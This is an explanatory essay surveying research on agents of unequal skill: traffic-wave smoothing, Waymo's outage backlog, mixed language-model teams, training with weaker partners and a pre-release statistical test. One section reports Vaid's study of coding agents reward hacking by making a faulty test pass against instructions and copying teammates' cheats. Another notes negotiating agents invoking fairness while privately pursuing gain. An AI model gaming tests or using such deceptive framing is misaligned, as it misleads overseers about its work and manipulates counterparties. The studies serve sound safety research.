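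Altruistic cars don't always help either. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) applies social value orientation to route choice across a whole network. If a road takes *t*(*f*) minutes when the traffic on it is *f*, a human driver compares routes by *t*(*f*), while an altruistic car compares them by *t*(*f*) + *f* × *t*′(*f*). The second term is the delay that one more car causes everyone else.

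If travel time on each road rises steadily with traffic, the effect depends on the network:

- Altruistic cars never increase total travel time if every route passes through the same points in the same order and drivers choose only between parallel roads from one point to the next.
- They change nothing if all routes take equally long when empty.
- On some other networks, a small number of them makes total travel time worse.

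One of the paper's networks shows how the last case happens. Two main routes are joined by a shortcut, and a separate direct road is slow but empty. With only human drivers, everyone's journey takes 13.89 minutes, if the paper's units are read as minutes. When 4% of the cars become altruistic and move to the direct road, their journeys take 18.34 minutes, over four minutes longer than before. Human drivers' journeys fall only to 13.72 minutes, because more of these drivers now use the shortcut, which adds the most delay for others. The overall average rises slightly, to 13.90 minutes.

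In another version of the network, total travel time fell as the share of altruistic cars grew, so a planner should calculate the effect before making cars altruistic. Yi and Wei prove that central control wouldn't help by itself when delays grow at least in proportion to traffic, because a controller that routes all the altruistic cars together reaches the same outcomes as altruistic cars that each choose their own route.

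### What a stronger agent owes a weaker one

It is doubtful that agents have a duty to route selflessly if doing so can fail even by its own standard, but they can still limit their self-interest. Anthropic notes that there are no policies or laws yet for AI agents that trade on people's behalf. The people who design agents and marketplaces therefore have to decide how far a stronger agent may use its advantage.

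The simplest view is that a stronger agent owes a weaker one nothing beyond the ordinary rules of trade. The agent works for its principal, the person or company it represents, and any money it concedes out of kindness is the principal's. Conceding to weak agents would also reward anyone who could appear weak, much as a car that always yields encourages people to step into the road. This argument is strong when both sides know roughly what they are agreeing to, but much weaker when the gain comes from a malfunction. If a seller's agent accepts a price below cost, against instructions, the seller did not meaningfully choose that price.

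Another answer is disclosure. People whose agents did worse in Project Deal didn't notice, so they had no reason to switch to a better one. If each agent had to state which model it used, its own user and the other side could at least see a mismatch. But Liang and Xu's results suggest that people would learn little from a model's name when the two agents come from different companies. A record of the prices each agent had achieved in the same role would be more useful, and the marketplace is best placed to publish it.

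Agents shouldn't have to disclose everything, since a buyer that reveals its budget may end up paying more. One workable rule is that an agent may keep its limits private but may not lie about them or about the goods. Some cases remain unclear even under this rule. Liang and Xu found agents that appealed to fairness in their messages while their private reasoning was about their own gain. "Let's split this fairly" can be an honest proposal from an agent that also profits by it, or a way to make a weaker agent stop calculating. The other agent can test the proposal by asking for the figures.

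The strictest approach limits how much a stronger agent can gain from its advantage. A rule requiring similar shares for both sides would be hard to apply, because it depends on knowing their costs and budgets, which both have reason to misstate. It would also leave people little reason to pay for a better agent. A ban on deals that lose money for one side needs less information. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for both parties whenever weaker models take part. A marketplace could run these checks using limits that each owner submits privately. Because the ban would apply to everyone, an agent that followed it wouldn't lose business to one that didn't.

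Where no marketplace does this, the stronger agent can still ask the other side to confirm an offer that looks like a mistake, such as a car priced at a tenth of its usual value. If the other agent's owner confirms the price, the principal is entitled to the bargain. If the owner withdraws the offer, the principal loses a windfall that might have ended in a dispute anyway. When an offer is only a few dollars worse than a better agent would have obtained, the more reasonable default is for the stronger agent to put its principal first.

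## How one agent's behaviour spreads through a mixed population

On a road or in a shared computer system, an agent's behaviour can affect agents it never deals with directly. When one driver brakes hard, the driver behind has to brake too, and a driver half a kilometre back may stop without seeing the cause. A few capable agents might therefore help everyone else by absorbing disturbances instead of passing them on. Experiments with cars show that this can work, at least over short distances. Among language-model agents, setting a good example has done little to steady the others, but an early warning can help.

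### Waves in a line of cars

A stop-and-go wave is a stretch of slow or standing traffic that moves backwards along a road, against the flow of cars. Each car brakes as it enters the wave, crawls or stops, and speeds up again as it leaves. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) reports that these waves travel at 10 to 20 km/h and can keep their shape for tens of kilometres. Traffic leaves a wave at a rate up to 25% below the road's capacity, so the wave wastes road space as well as time and fuel.

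A traffic wave can start without an accident or a bottleneck. A driver who notices late that the car ahead has slowed must brake a little harder than that car did, and the next driver must brake harder still. This line of cars lacks string stability, meaning that a disturbance grows as it passes back.

In a simplified example, each human-driven car enlarges any dip in speed by 10%, while a smoothing car passes on only 60% of the dip it receives. One smoothing car and *n* human-driven cars together multiply the dip by 0.6 × 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>. The dip shrinks with five human-driven cars (0.97) but grows with six (1.06), so one smoothing car can offset at most five human-driven cars.

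The difference compounds from one group of cars to the next. After ten groups with five human-driven cars each, a 5 km/h dip in speed has shrunk to about 3.5 km/h, but after ten groups with six, it has grown to 9.2 km/h.

The threshold depends heavily on how much each human driver enlarges the dip. If that were 2% instead of 10%, the same smoothing car could offset 25 drivers. Real traffic is also less regular than this. A car reacts differently to slow and fast changes in speed, and a dip can't keep growing once the cars have stopped.

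### One smoothing car on a ring

On a closed ring, the dip in speed keeps returning to the same smoothing car. If 20 human-driven cars each enlarge the dip by 10%, together they multiply it by 6.7 per lap, so the smoothing car would have to pass on less than 15% of the dip that reaches it for the dip to shrink with each lap.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tried this with real cars. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 m around and controlled the speed of only one. They told the other drivers to follow the car ahead as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up if a gap opened, so that nobody else would smooth the traffic by accident. A stop-and-go wave appeared within three minutes in every run, and they let it persist for at least 45 seconds before intervening.

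They tried three ways of controlling the car:

- A program called FollowerStopper held a set speed whenever the gap ahead was large enough, and slowed or stopped when it wasn't. The researchers chose the speed from outside.
- A trained driver followed much the same rule by watching the speedometer, after an observer had worked out the traffic's average speed.
- A second program estimated the average speed by itself, from the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, which was about one lap. It sped up slightly when the gap ahead became large.

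All three drove at a steady speed close to the average. The gap ahead grew when the car in front sped away and shrank when that car braked, so the smoothing car seldom had to brake.

| Control method | Variation in speed | Hard braking | Fuel use | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | −81% | −99% | −43% | +14% |
| Trained driver | −50% | −76% | −22% | +10% |
| Program that estimates the average speed | −55% | −74% | −28% | −3% |

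For each method, the table compares the period just after the wave appeared with the best period under control in the same run. With one run per method, it is weak evidence about which method is better. Even within one run, FollowerStopper at the same 7.5 m/s setting reduced the standard deviation of speed to 0.64 m/s the first time and 1.14 m/s the second.

The changes within that run are better evidence that the smoothing car caused the improvement. When Stern and colleagues raised the car's speed from 7.5 to 8.0 m/s, slightly faster than the traffic could sustain, the wave returned. It faded when they lowered the speed again and came back when they switched the program off.

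The trained driver's result shows that a person can smooth traffic without automation. Doing so requires steady driving and a good estimate of the average speed, which ordinary drivers in a wave don't have.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 a research consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea on a busy motorway near Nashville, running 100 partly automated vehicles with several control programs (*Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, 2025). *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) describes a two-layer system in which a central planner sent target speeds over the mobile phone network and a program in each car adjusted the cruise control to follow them.

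Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, analysed traffic from three mornings of the test, using 276 cameras along a 4.2-mile stretch. They couldn't know how the traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and the days differed too much for a direct comparison, so they sorted the surrounding cars by distance behind the nearest active controlled car. Cars close behind varied less in speed and used less fuel than those farther back. In slower traffic on the last day, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 m of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 m.

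These are measurements of real traffic, but they don't isolate the controlled cars' effect. The cars close behind were also slower on average. Jang and colleagues estimated fuel use per second from each car's movements, and a slower car may use less per second without using less per mile. They call the results preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, looked closely at one of the 100 cars as it met one wave. The variance of speed among cars up to 400 m behind it was 52% lower than among those up to 1,400 m ahead. The effect faded further back:

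| Cars included behind the controlled car | Speed variance compared with the cars ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

In a lane without a controlled car, the wave passed through the whole stretch. This supports the claim that the controlled car absorbed the wave, but one wave isn't enough to tell how often that would happen.

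If the benefit lasts about 600 m, each lane needs at least one smoothing car every 600 m. With cars spaced 25 m apart, that would be about one car in 24, or 4% of the traffic. This rough estimate assumes that every smoothing car works as well as this one did.

Most of the specific figures for fuel savings come from simulation. When Jang and colleagues replayed a recorded traffic jam with 4% controlled cars, average fuel economy rose by 9.1%, and in another replay with 5%, by 12.7%. Their simulator had a single lane, with an optional model of cars moving in and out of it, and they chose settings for the simulated human drivers that let traffic waves grow.

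In *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) used nine weeks of data from the same motorway to calculate how much smoothing might reduce emissions. They reconstructed cars' journeys from measured speeds and smoothed each one, keeping its length and duration the same and letting the car fall at most 0.1 miles behind its original position. Carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars fell by 9.8% to 14.1%, depending on the lane. This is an estimate for nearly ideal smoothing, and no fleet has yet achieved such a saving.

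The simulations also suggest that a car's program must take the traffic behind it into account for the whole line to save fuel. An early version of the program was rewarded only for its own car's fuel use and comfort, and the line as a whole didn't save fuel even when that car did. Jang and colleagues then included the fuel use of 24 human-driven cars behind it in the reward, and the whole line's fuel economy rose about 20% above the baseline. They also gave the program more information and a longer planning horizon, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

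### Why an open road is harder

On the ring, nobody could overtake the smoothing car or take the space in front of it. On a motorway, drivers in other lanes may be tempted to move into the gap that absorbs a wave. Ji and colleagues note that smoothing can require a gap of up to 0.2 miles (about 320 m), and that in earlier field tests some drivers cut in and impatient drivers tailgated. Each driver who cuts in shortens the gap. In the test by Hayat and colleagues, a close cut-in could also switch the program off, leaving the human driver to restore the gap.

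Drivers stuck behind a smoothing car can overtake it in another lane and carry on into the wave. Their lane changes can also start new waves. A smoothing car in one lane therefore controls traffic much less on a motorway than it did on the ring.

According to Ji and colleagues, the ring also had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times what is typical on real roads. All the cars stayed below 30 mph, so the percentages from the ring shouldn't be applied directly to a motorway.

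A good target speed is also harder to find on a highway. An observer could calculate it on the ring, but the planner on Interstate 24 relied on traffic data that was about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes in segments of 500 to 800 m. On one test day, the planner's server responded slowly or not at all.

A car that slows down to absorb one wave can start another behind it, which He and colleagues call a secondary wave. They describe a test, published in 2010, of variable speed limits on 14 km of the Dutch A12 motorway. The lower limits removed some waves but triggered secondary ones in other cases. One theoretical analysis concluded that absorbing a wave works only when fewer cars arrive than the road can carry. As He and colleagues point out, waves wouldn't sustain themselves under that condition, yet on real roads they do.

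### When every car asks for help at once

Stopping and asking for help is a reasonable fallback for one confused car, but it can cause serious trouble when many cars do it at the same time for the same reason. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how its driverless cars handled a power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The outage caused a sudden rise in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the outage itself. It paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

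Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new and said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It also planned to send the cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute from cars and normally receive four. If an outage raises the number of requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait half an hour for an answer. Together the cars block the streets, even though each one has followed a cautious rule.

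Bryant Walker Smith, who has long criticized weak planning for such events, responded in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* by arguing that stopping in a live lane isn't an acceptable fallback just because the car is waiting for help. If a car pauses where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably classify its system as level 3 on the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over, instead of level 4, where the system must reach a safe state by itself.

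Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their connection or rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have managed the queue of requests badly. Waymo's description of a backlog fits the last explanation best, though it doesn't show whether better sorting would have helped or the company had too few staff. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case the order of the answers matters, because a car in the middle can't move until the one at the front does, and helping the front car may free several more.

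Smith wants companies, regulators and local officials to plan together for such emergencies, including lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. He also asks Waymo to explain its failures in more detail, which is reasonable because Waymo's post gives the number of signals crossed but not how many cars stopped or for how long. Crash statistics don't cover these stops, because a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything. Waymo's planned changes should help in the next power cut, but a different event could still make the whole fleet send requests for help at once.

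The same problem could affect language-model agents that need a person's approval for every irreversible step. If one owner runs 500 agents and a faulty service confuses all of them, the owner may receive 500 requests within a minute. The owner can answer slowly, which leaves work unfinished, or approve requests without reading them, which defeats the purpose of asking. Agents would cope better if they could first reach a safe stopping point and release any files or accounts that others need. The owner should then start by answering the agents that are holding up others.

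### Does one capable agent steady a team?

Cars that smoothed traffic improved the driving of people who didn't know how to smooth it. A strong language model might similarly help weaker partners coordinate. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues tested mixed teams in ALEM, a simulated world where agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight (*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, 2026).

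Each team has a warrior, a forager and a miner, who can send each other messages. Agents earn the base reward for ordinary progress in the game and the coordination reward for tasks they do together, either by acting in the same step or by one agent finishing what another began shortly before. Both scores are percentages of the maximum possible reward.

The researchers compared each mixed team's score with the average score its three models got when each played with two copies of itself. The table shows the differences in percentage points at the hardest setting.

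| Warrior, forager and miner | Base reward | Coordination reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | +2.0 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | +1.8 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | −0.1 | −6.9 |
| The same three models with their roles rotated | +1.0 | −3.3 |
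| Average | +1.1 | −3.3 |

Coordination fell in all six teams, by an average of 3.3 points, which is about a third of what the same models scored when teamed with their own copies. Base reward rose in five of the six, probably because the team earns the reward for an achievement as soon as any member unlocks it. One strong agent can raise the base reward this way without making its partners better.

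The two teams that combined Gemini with two Gemma models are the clearest test of whether a good coordinator improves the rest of its team. When each model worked only with copies of itself, Gemini scored 17.5% on coordination, Gemma 4 26B scored 9.5% and Gemma 4 31B scored 8.8%. The mixed team scored 5.0% with Gemini as warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as miner. Both Gemma models did at least slightly better with copies of themselves than with Gemini, the best coordinator in the study.

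Gemini's advantage seems to depend on how others respond to its messages. Without messages, a team of Gemini copies scored only 5.3%. About 36% of Gemini's messages dealt with the timing of joint actions, compared with 22% of those from Gemma 4 31B. Coordinating the timing helps only if the partner reaches the right place in time. Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may also differ in how they communicate and how far ahead they plan.

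They treat these results as initial evidence because the tests covered six teams in a single game, mostly with ten runs each. The results also don't show that every mixed team is worse off, since four of the six came within 0.7 points of their baseline on the combined score.

### How cheating spreads

Good coordination failed to spread in ALEM, but bad behaviour can spread much more easily. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could pass a programming test only by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded to earn a passing score.

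Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade the agent to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labelled accepted or rejected.

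Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions, most of them using one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives that model's results from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
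| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In the experiments with automatic labels, most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected.

Vaid offers two explanations, which can both be true. Agents may take an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, and the cheat also shows them how to pass the faulty test. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

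Permission alone can also start the cheating. In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated although their record was still empty. The team instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, though Vaid describes the cheating as spontaneous. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

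A population's response to one cheater depends on which models it contains. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 17% of the time without such a cheat in the record and 58% of the time with one. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid built networks of 256 agents to test whether honest agents could contain the spread of cheating. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, and the record of that work carried no labels. One agent always cheated, and 64 agents, a quarter of the population, always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later.

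The single cheater can't have caused all of the cheating. Only six agents had it as a neighbour, about 3% of those free to choose, yet 11% cheated in the first round. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty. Agents that stayed honest but silent may therefore have made cheating slightly more common, because their failures showed others that honest work didn't pass.

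Speaking up worked better, and cheating in the networks reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In the smaller teams, a warning in the team chat worked far better if it came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, but 82% did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. With one cheater and no labels, a single warning cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. A note beside the honest agent's code in the record, rather than in the chat, had almost no effect.

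Cheating didn't always carry over to the next problem. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that began with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these rates don't show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

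### What messages lack

In a single lane, every driver behind a car that smooths traffic has to follow it. When agents use a shared record, an honest agent that refuses to repeat a cheat can't keep it from the others, because every agent can read every entry directly. Similarly, the smoothing car can't hold back drivers in the next lane.

The drivers behind the smoothing car slowed down because it did, without having to understand or trust it. Language-model agents have to interpret what they read and decide whether to act on it, so a good plan from Gemini may not change what a weaker partner does.

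A car can pass on only part of a dip in speed by slowing down less than the car ahead, but an agent that receives a false statement or a cheat usually either repeats it or doesn't. The agent can express doubt, but the next reader may not preserve that doubt. A cheat also stays in the record until someone removes it, whereas a dip in speed disappears once the traffic has smoothed out.

People who run a group of agents can recreate some of these features. They can send all work through a checker before anyone else sees it, so that nobody can bypass the check. Vaid's AI reviewer read every submission, but the rejected code still appeared in the record, which a stricter system would prevent. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread.

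Such a checker needs enough capacity for busy periods, or it will create the same kind of backlog as Waymo's confirmation requests did. It also needs the original evidence, since a strong model at the end of a delegation chain usually repeats an error it can't see. Claude Opus 5.5 would have been a good choice in these experiments, but Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. An owner should therefore choose a checker by how it behaves on the same kind of work when it can see other agents' cheats being accepted.

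## Training and testing with partners of different skill

How an agent treats a weaker partner depends a lot on whom it trained with. A self-play agent has only worked with its equal, so it has had no reason to learn what to do when a partner stands still or fetches the wrong thing. Developers can include weaker partners in the training population and test the finished agent with partners it has never met. Taylor-Davies and colleagues point out that research on ad hoc teamwork has mostly varied teammates' styles of play, and only some recent work has varied their abilities.

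### Fictitious Co-Play

Much of the later work builds on Fictitious Co-Play, a training method from DeepMind. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used it to train agents for *Overcooked* kitchens:

1. They trained 32 agents separately through self-play, each from a different random start, so the agents settled on different conventions.
2. They kept three saved copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one from before any training, one from when it had reached half of its final score, and one from the end. This gave 96 partners of varying skill at no extra training cost.
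3. They trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96. The partners no longer learned anything, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

To see whether the weaker checkpoints mattered, they also trained agents with fully trained partners only. A third version also used fully trained partners, but with different network designs. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game.

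| Test partner | With weaker checkpoints | Fully trained partners only | Fully trained, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The drop in the last row is expected, because only the agents in the first column had practised with untrained partners. The first row is better evidence, since none of these agents had trained on human play. Varied skill mattered more than population size. With checkpoints from four agents, the score with the imitation of human players was 8.4, compared with 4.7 for 32 fully trained agents. The score rose to 10.6 with checkpoints from 32 agents and hardly changed beyond that.

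The result held with real people in an online study, where 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a variety of agents. They delivered the most soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and preferred it to every other agent. Removing the weaker checkpoints again lowered the score significantly. People often stood still, which agents trained only with skilled partners had rarely seen. Some participants complained of agents that got stuck until the participant moved out of the way.

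These skill levels are crude, though. An untrained network presses buttons at random, and even a complete beginner doesn't play like that.

### Later ways to build a population

Several later methods produce more varied styles of play. Developers can reward a population for acting unpredictably as a whole, or give each partner slightly different incentives, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead trains a model of how partners behave and uses it to generate new partners.

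State-Blocked Coordination gives partners an obstacle to work around. In this method, from Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, a partner trains in a virtual copy of the task where one situation, such as standing in a certain corner, carries a penalty:

partner's reward = normal reward − *α* if the next state is blocked

The partner is penalised for reaching a blocked state, so it learns to finish the job another way. Blocking a different state produces a different partner. In practice the penalty also applies near the blocked state and grows as the partner gets closer.

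Some blocks would make a partner useless, such as one in front of the only supply of plates. The program therefore estimates Δ*V*, how much each block lowers the score, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to e<sup>−*β*Δ*V*</sup>. It raises *β* from 0 to 1 during training, so it tries all blocks equally at first and then increasingly avoids those that lower the score most. The main agent trains on the ordinary task, half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners. It never learns which state its partner is avoiding.

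In one test, four agents on a small grid each had to reach a different goal. They can divide the goals in 24 ways, so agents that trained separately easily choose the same goal. Agents trained with State-Blocked Coordination scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play, where they were paired with separately trained partners. Fictitious Co-Play agents fell from 987 in self-play to 236 in cross-play. In a test with 40 human players, State-Blocked Coordination also did best in all five *Overcooked* kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

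The comparison is not entirely fair to Fictitious Co-Play. Kang and colleagues took its checkpoints one third and two thirds of the way through training and at the end, so its population had no untrained partners. They also used 10 original agents instead of 32, and 30 million training steps instead of a billion. The results show that State-Blocked Coordination is effective with little training, but not that it beats Fictitious Co-Play as originally designed.

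The main agent needed to train with both kinds of partner. In one kitchen, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the partners that avoid blocked states, and to 69 without the copies of itself. But a partner that takes a detour can still be quick and attentive, so this method doesn't prepare an agent for slow or inattentive partners.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) train agents with simulated partners that have built-in weaknesses. In their game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. The simulated partners see the craft's position after a delay, need time to press a key and to recover afterwards, and miss small changes in speed and tilt. These limits come from studies of human perception and reaction time. The agents trained with these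 partners did about as well as Fictitious Co-Play agents when both played with the same unfamiliar partners, so training with slow partners did not noticeably worsen their play with quick ones.

### Chess with a weaker partner

Sometimes the best way to help a weaker partner is to play worse moves. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two existing chess programs. Leela plays far better than any human, while Maia imitates human players of a chosen rating, here 1100, which is roughly the 20th percentile on a large chess site.

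In the tag-team version of the game, each side has a strong and a weak player. Before every move a coin toss decides which of the two plays, and they can't consult each other. A brilliant move by the strong player may be useless if the weak one has to follow it up. The researchers built three strong players for this setting:

- Tree searches ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions.
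- Expector looks two moves ahead, averages over who might play them, and picks the move with the best expected chance of winning. It has models of all the other players.
- Attuned is a copy of Leela that received further training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

Each of them teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and another Maia. The table gives the share of points won, with a draw counting as half a win.

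| Strong player | Tag team | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three beat Leela in the same team role, although Leela beat them by a wide margin in ordinary chess. The last row shows that being weaker and more like Maia doesn't fully explain their wins. They also won in a second version of the game, in which the strong player names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move.

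Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning. Expector's moves reduced it by 1.37 percentage points on average and Leela's by 1.16. But Expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move and Leela's partner lost 4.21, a difference that more than made up for Expector's weaker moves.

Part of this advantage came from setting traps for the opposing Maia rather than from helping a partner. A version of Expector that only set traps won 62.5% of the points, and one that only helped its own partner still beat Leela, with 57.0%.

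The benefit didn't always carry over to a different partner. Agents built for the 1100-rated Maia lost to Leela in three of six tests with the 1900-rated Maia. Agents built for the 1900-rated Maia won all six tests with the 1100-rated Maia. Hamade and colleagues think the agents built for weaker play took risks to set traps that a better player avoids. If a developer has to guess how skilled the weaker players will be, it seems safer to guess too high.

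A language-model developer could borrow the idea behind Attuned. A strong model would work on a task until a random moment, when a weaker model would take over. Training would reward the strong model if the weaker one finished the task. This should favour clear notes and orderly intermediate steps over clever shortcuts, but the chess results don't show that the method would work for language models.

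### A statistical test before release

Better training makes bad behaviour less likely without ruling it out. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* adds a safety test between training and release. The developer supplies several candidate agents, a log of earlier games with the teammates, a list of types that the teammates might be, and a measure of good behaviour with a minimum score *d*. An algorithm then does the following:

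1. It splits the log in two. From one part, it estimates how the game responds to actions and which type each teammate is.
2. From the other part, it estimates how each candidate would have scored on the measure. The candidates didn't play these games, so the algorithm reweights them. If a candidate would choose a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the agent that actually played chose it with probability 0.3, the action counts double. These weights multiply over the course of a game.
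3. It calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate's average score and rejects the candidate if the bound is below *d*.
4. It releases the remaining candidate with the highest expected reward, or returns "No Solution" if none remains.

The test requires Pr(*g*(*P*) ≥ *d*) ≥ 1 − *δ*, where *g*(*P*) is the true average score of candidate *P* and *δ* is the accepted risk of a wrong approval. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the algorithm divides *δ* by the number of candidates.

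Suppose the minimum is 0.80 and a single candidate averages 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.30. After 20 games, the 95% lower bound is 0.90 − 1.73 × 0.30/√20, or 0.78, so the algorithm withholds the agent. If the average is the same after 200 games, the bound is 0.86, so the agent passes. The agent is equally good in both cases, but after 20 games the evidence is too weak.

In a simple coordination game, choosing the agent with the best expected reward gave an unacceptable agent 10% to 25% of the time without the test, and never with it. But the test needs a lot of data. In level-based foraging, the algorithm needed at least 5,000 recorded games before it released agents regularly, and with 10,000 it still released none in about a quarter of attempts.

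The guarantee covers the average score, so an agent that almost always behaves well but occasionally behaves disastrously can pass. It also assumes that the teammates behave as they did in the log, whichever candidate joins them. A wrong list of types is less serious, because the reweighting remains correct on average and the estimates mainly become less precise.

Reweighting is probably impractical for a language-model agent, because a single message involves hundreds of small choices and the weights would quickly become extreme. A developer can instead keep the release rule and collect new runs with each candidate.

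### A testing procedure for a language-model agent

The procedure below combines these ideas. It is a proposal based on the research, and no experiment has validated it as a whole.

1. Choose the test partners before training starts and keep them out of it. Include models from several developers, with a strong, a middling and a weak one from each.
2. Give every partner the same tasks under the same starting conditions.
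3. Run each task in both roles, so that the agent sometimes delegates and sometimes receives the work.
4. Weaken some partners in controlled ways without changing the task.
5. Include tasks where cooperation isn't worthwhile.
6. Run the agent alone, and the best member of each team alone, on the same tasks.
7. Decide in advance what counts as a failure, and report the worst partners as well as the average.

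Cross-play scoring already includes swapping roles, but the score for each role should also be reported separately, because an agent that delegates well may follow instructions badly. Hamade and colleagues paired their chess games in a similar way, replaying each sequence of coin tosses with the colours swapped so that a lucky sequence helped both teams equally. For language-model agents, the runs before and after the swap should use the same files and have the same tool failures at the same times.

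A weak model from one company and a strong one from another differ in style and conventions as well as skill, so comparing results with the two doesn't show the effect of skill alone. The developer should also test with weakened versions of a single model, made by giving it less time to reason, a shorter memory or fewer tools. If the score falls gradually as the partner gets weaker, the agent is coping. A sudden collapse suggests that the agent depends on something the partner can no longer do.

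Taylor-Davies and colleagues describe two opposite failures, which can show up in the tasks where cooperation isn't worthwhile. An over-collaborative agent pursues joint goals its partner doesn't share, and an under-collaborative one misses joint goals within reach. They measure how much more often an agent pursues joint goals when its partner shares all its goals than when it shares none. A difference near zero means the agent isn't taking its partner's goals into account, even if its average score looks fine.

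Running the agent alone shows whether the partner adds anything, and comparing the team with its best member shows whether a single model would be enough. The partners should also include copies of the agent, because Gemini coordinated well with its own copies in the ALEM world but not in mixed teams.

An agent can have a high average success rate across partners and still fail completely with one of them. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time with each of ten partners, while another succeeds 95% of the time with nine of them and never with the tenth. The second agent has the higher average, 85.5% to 80%, but is the worse choice for an owner who can't control which partners it meets.

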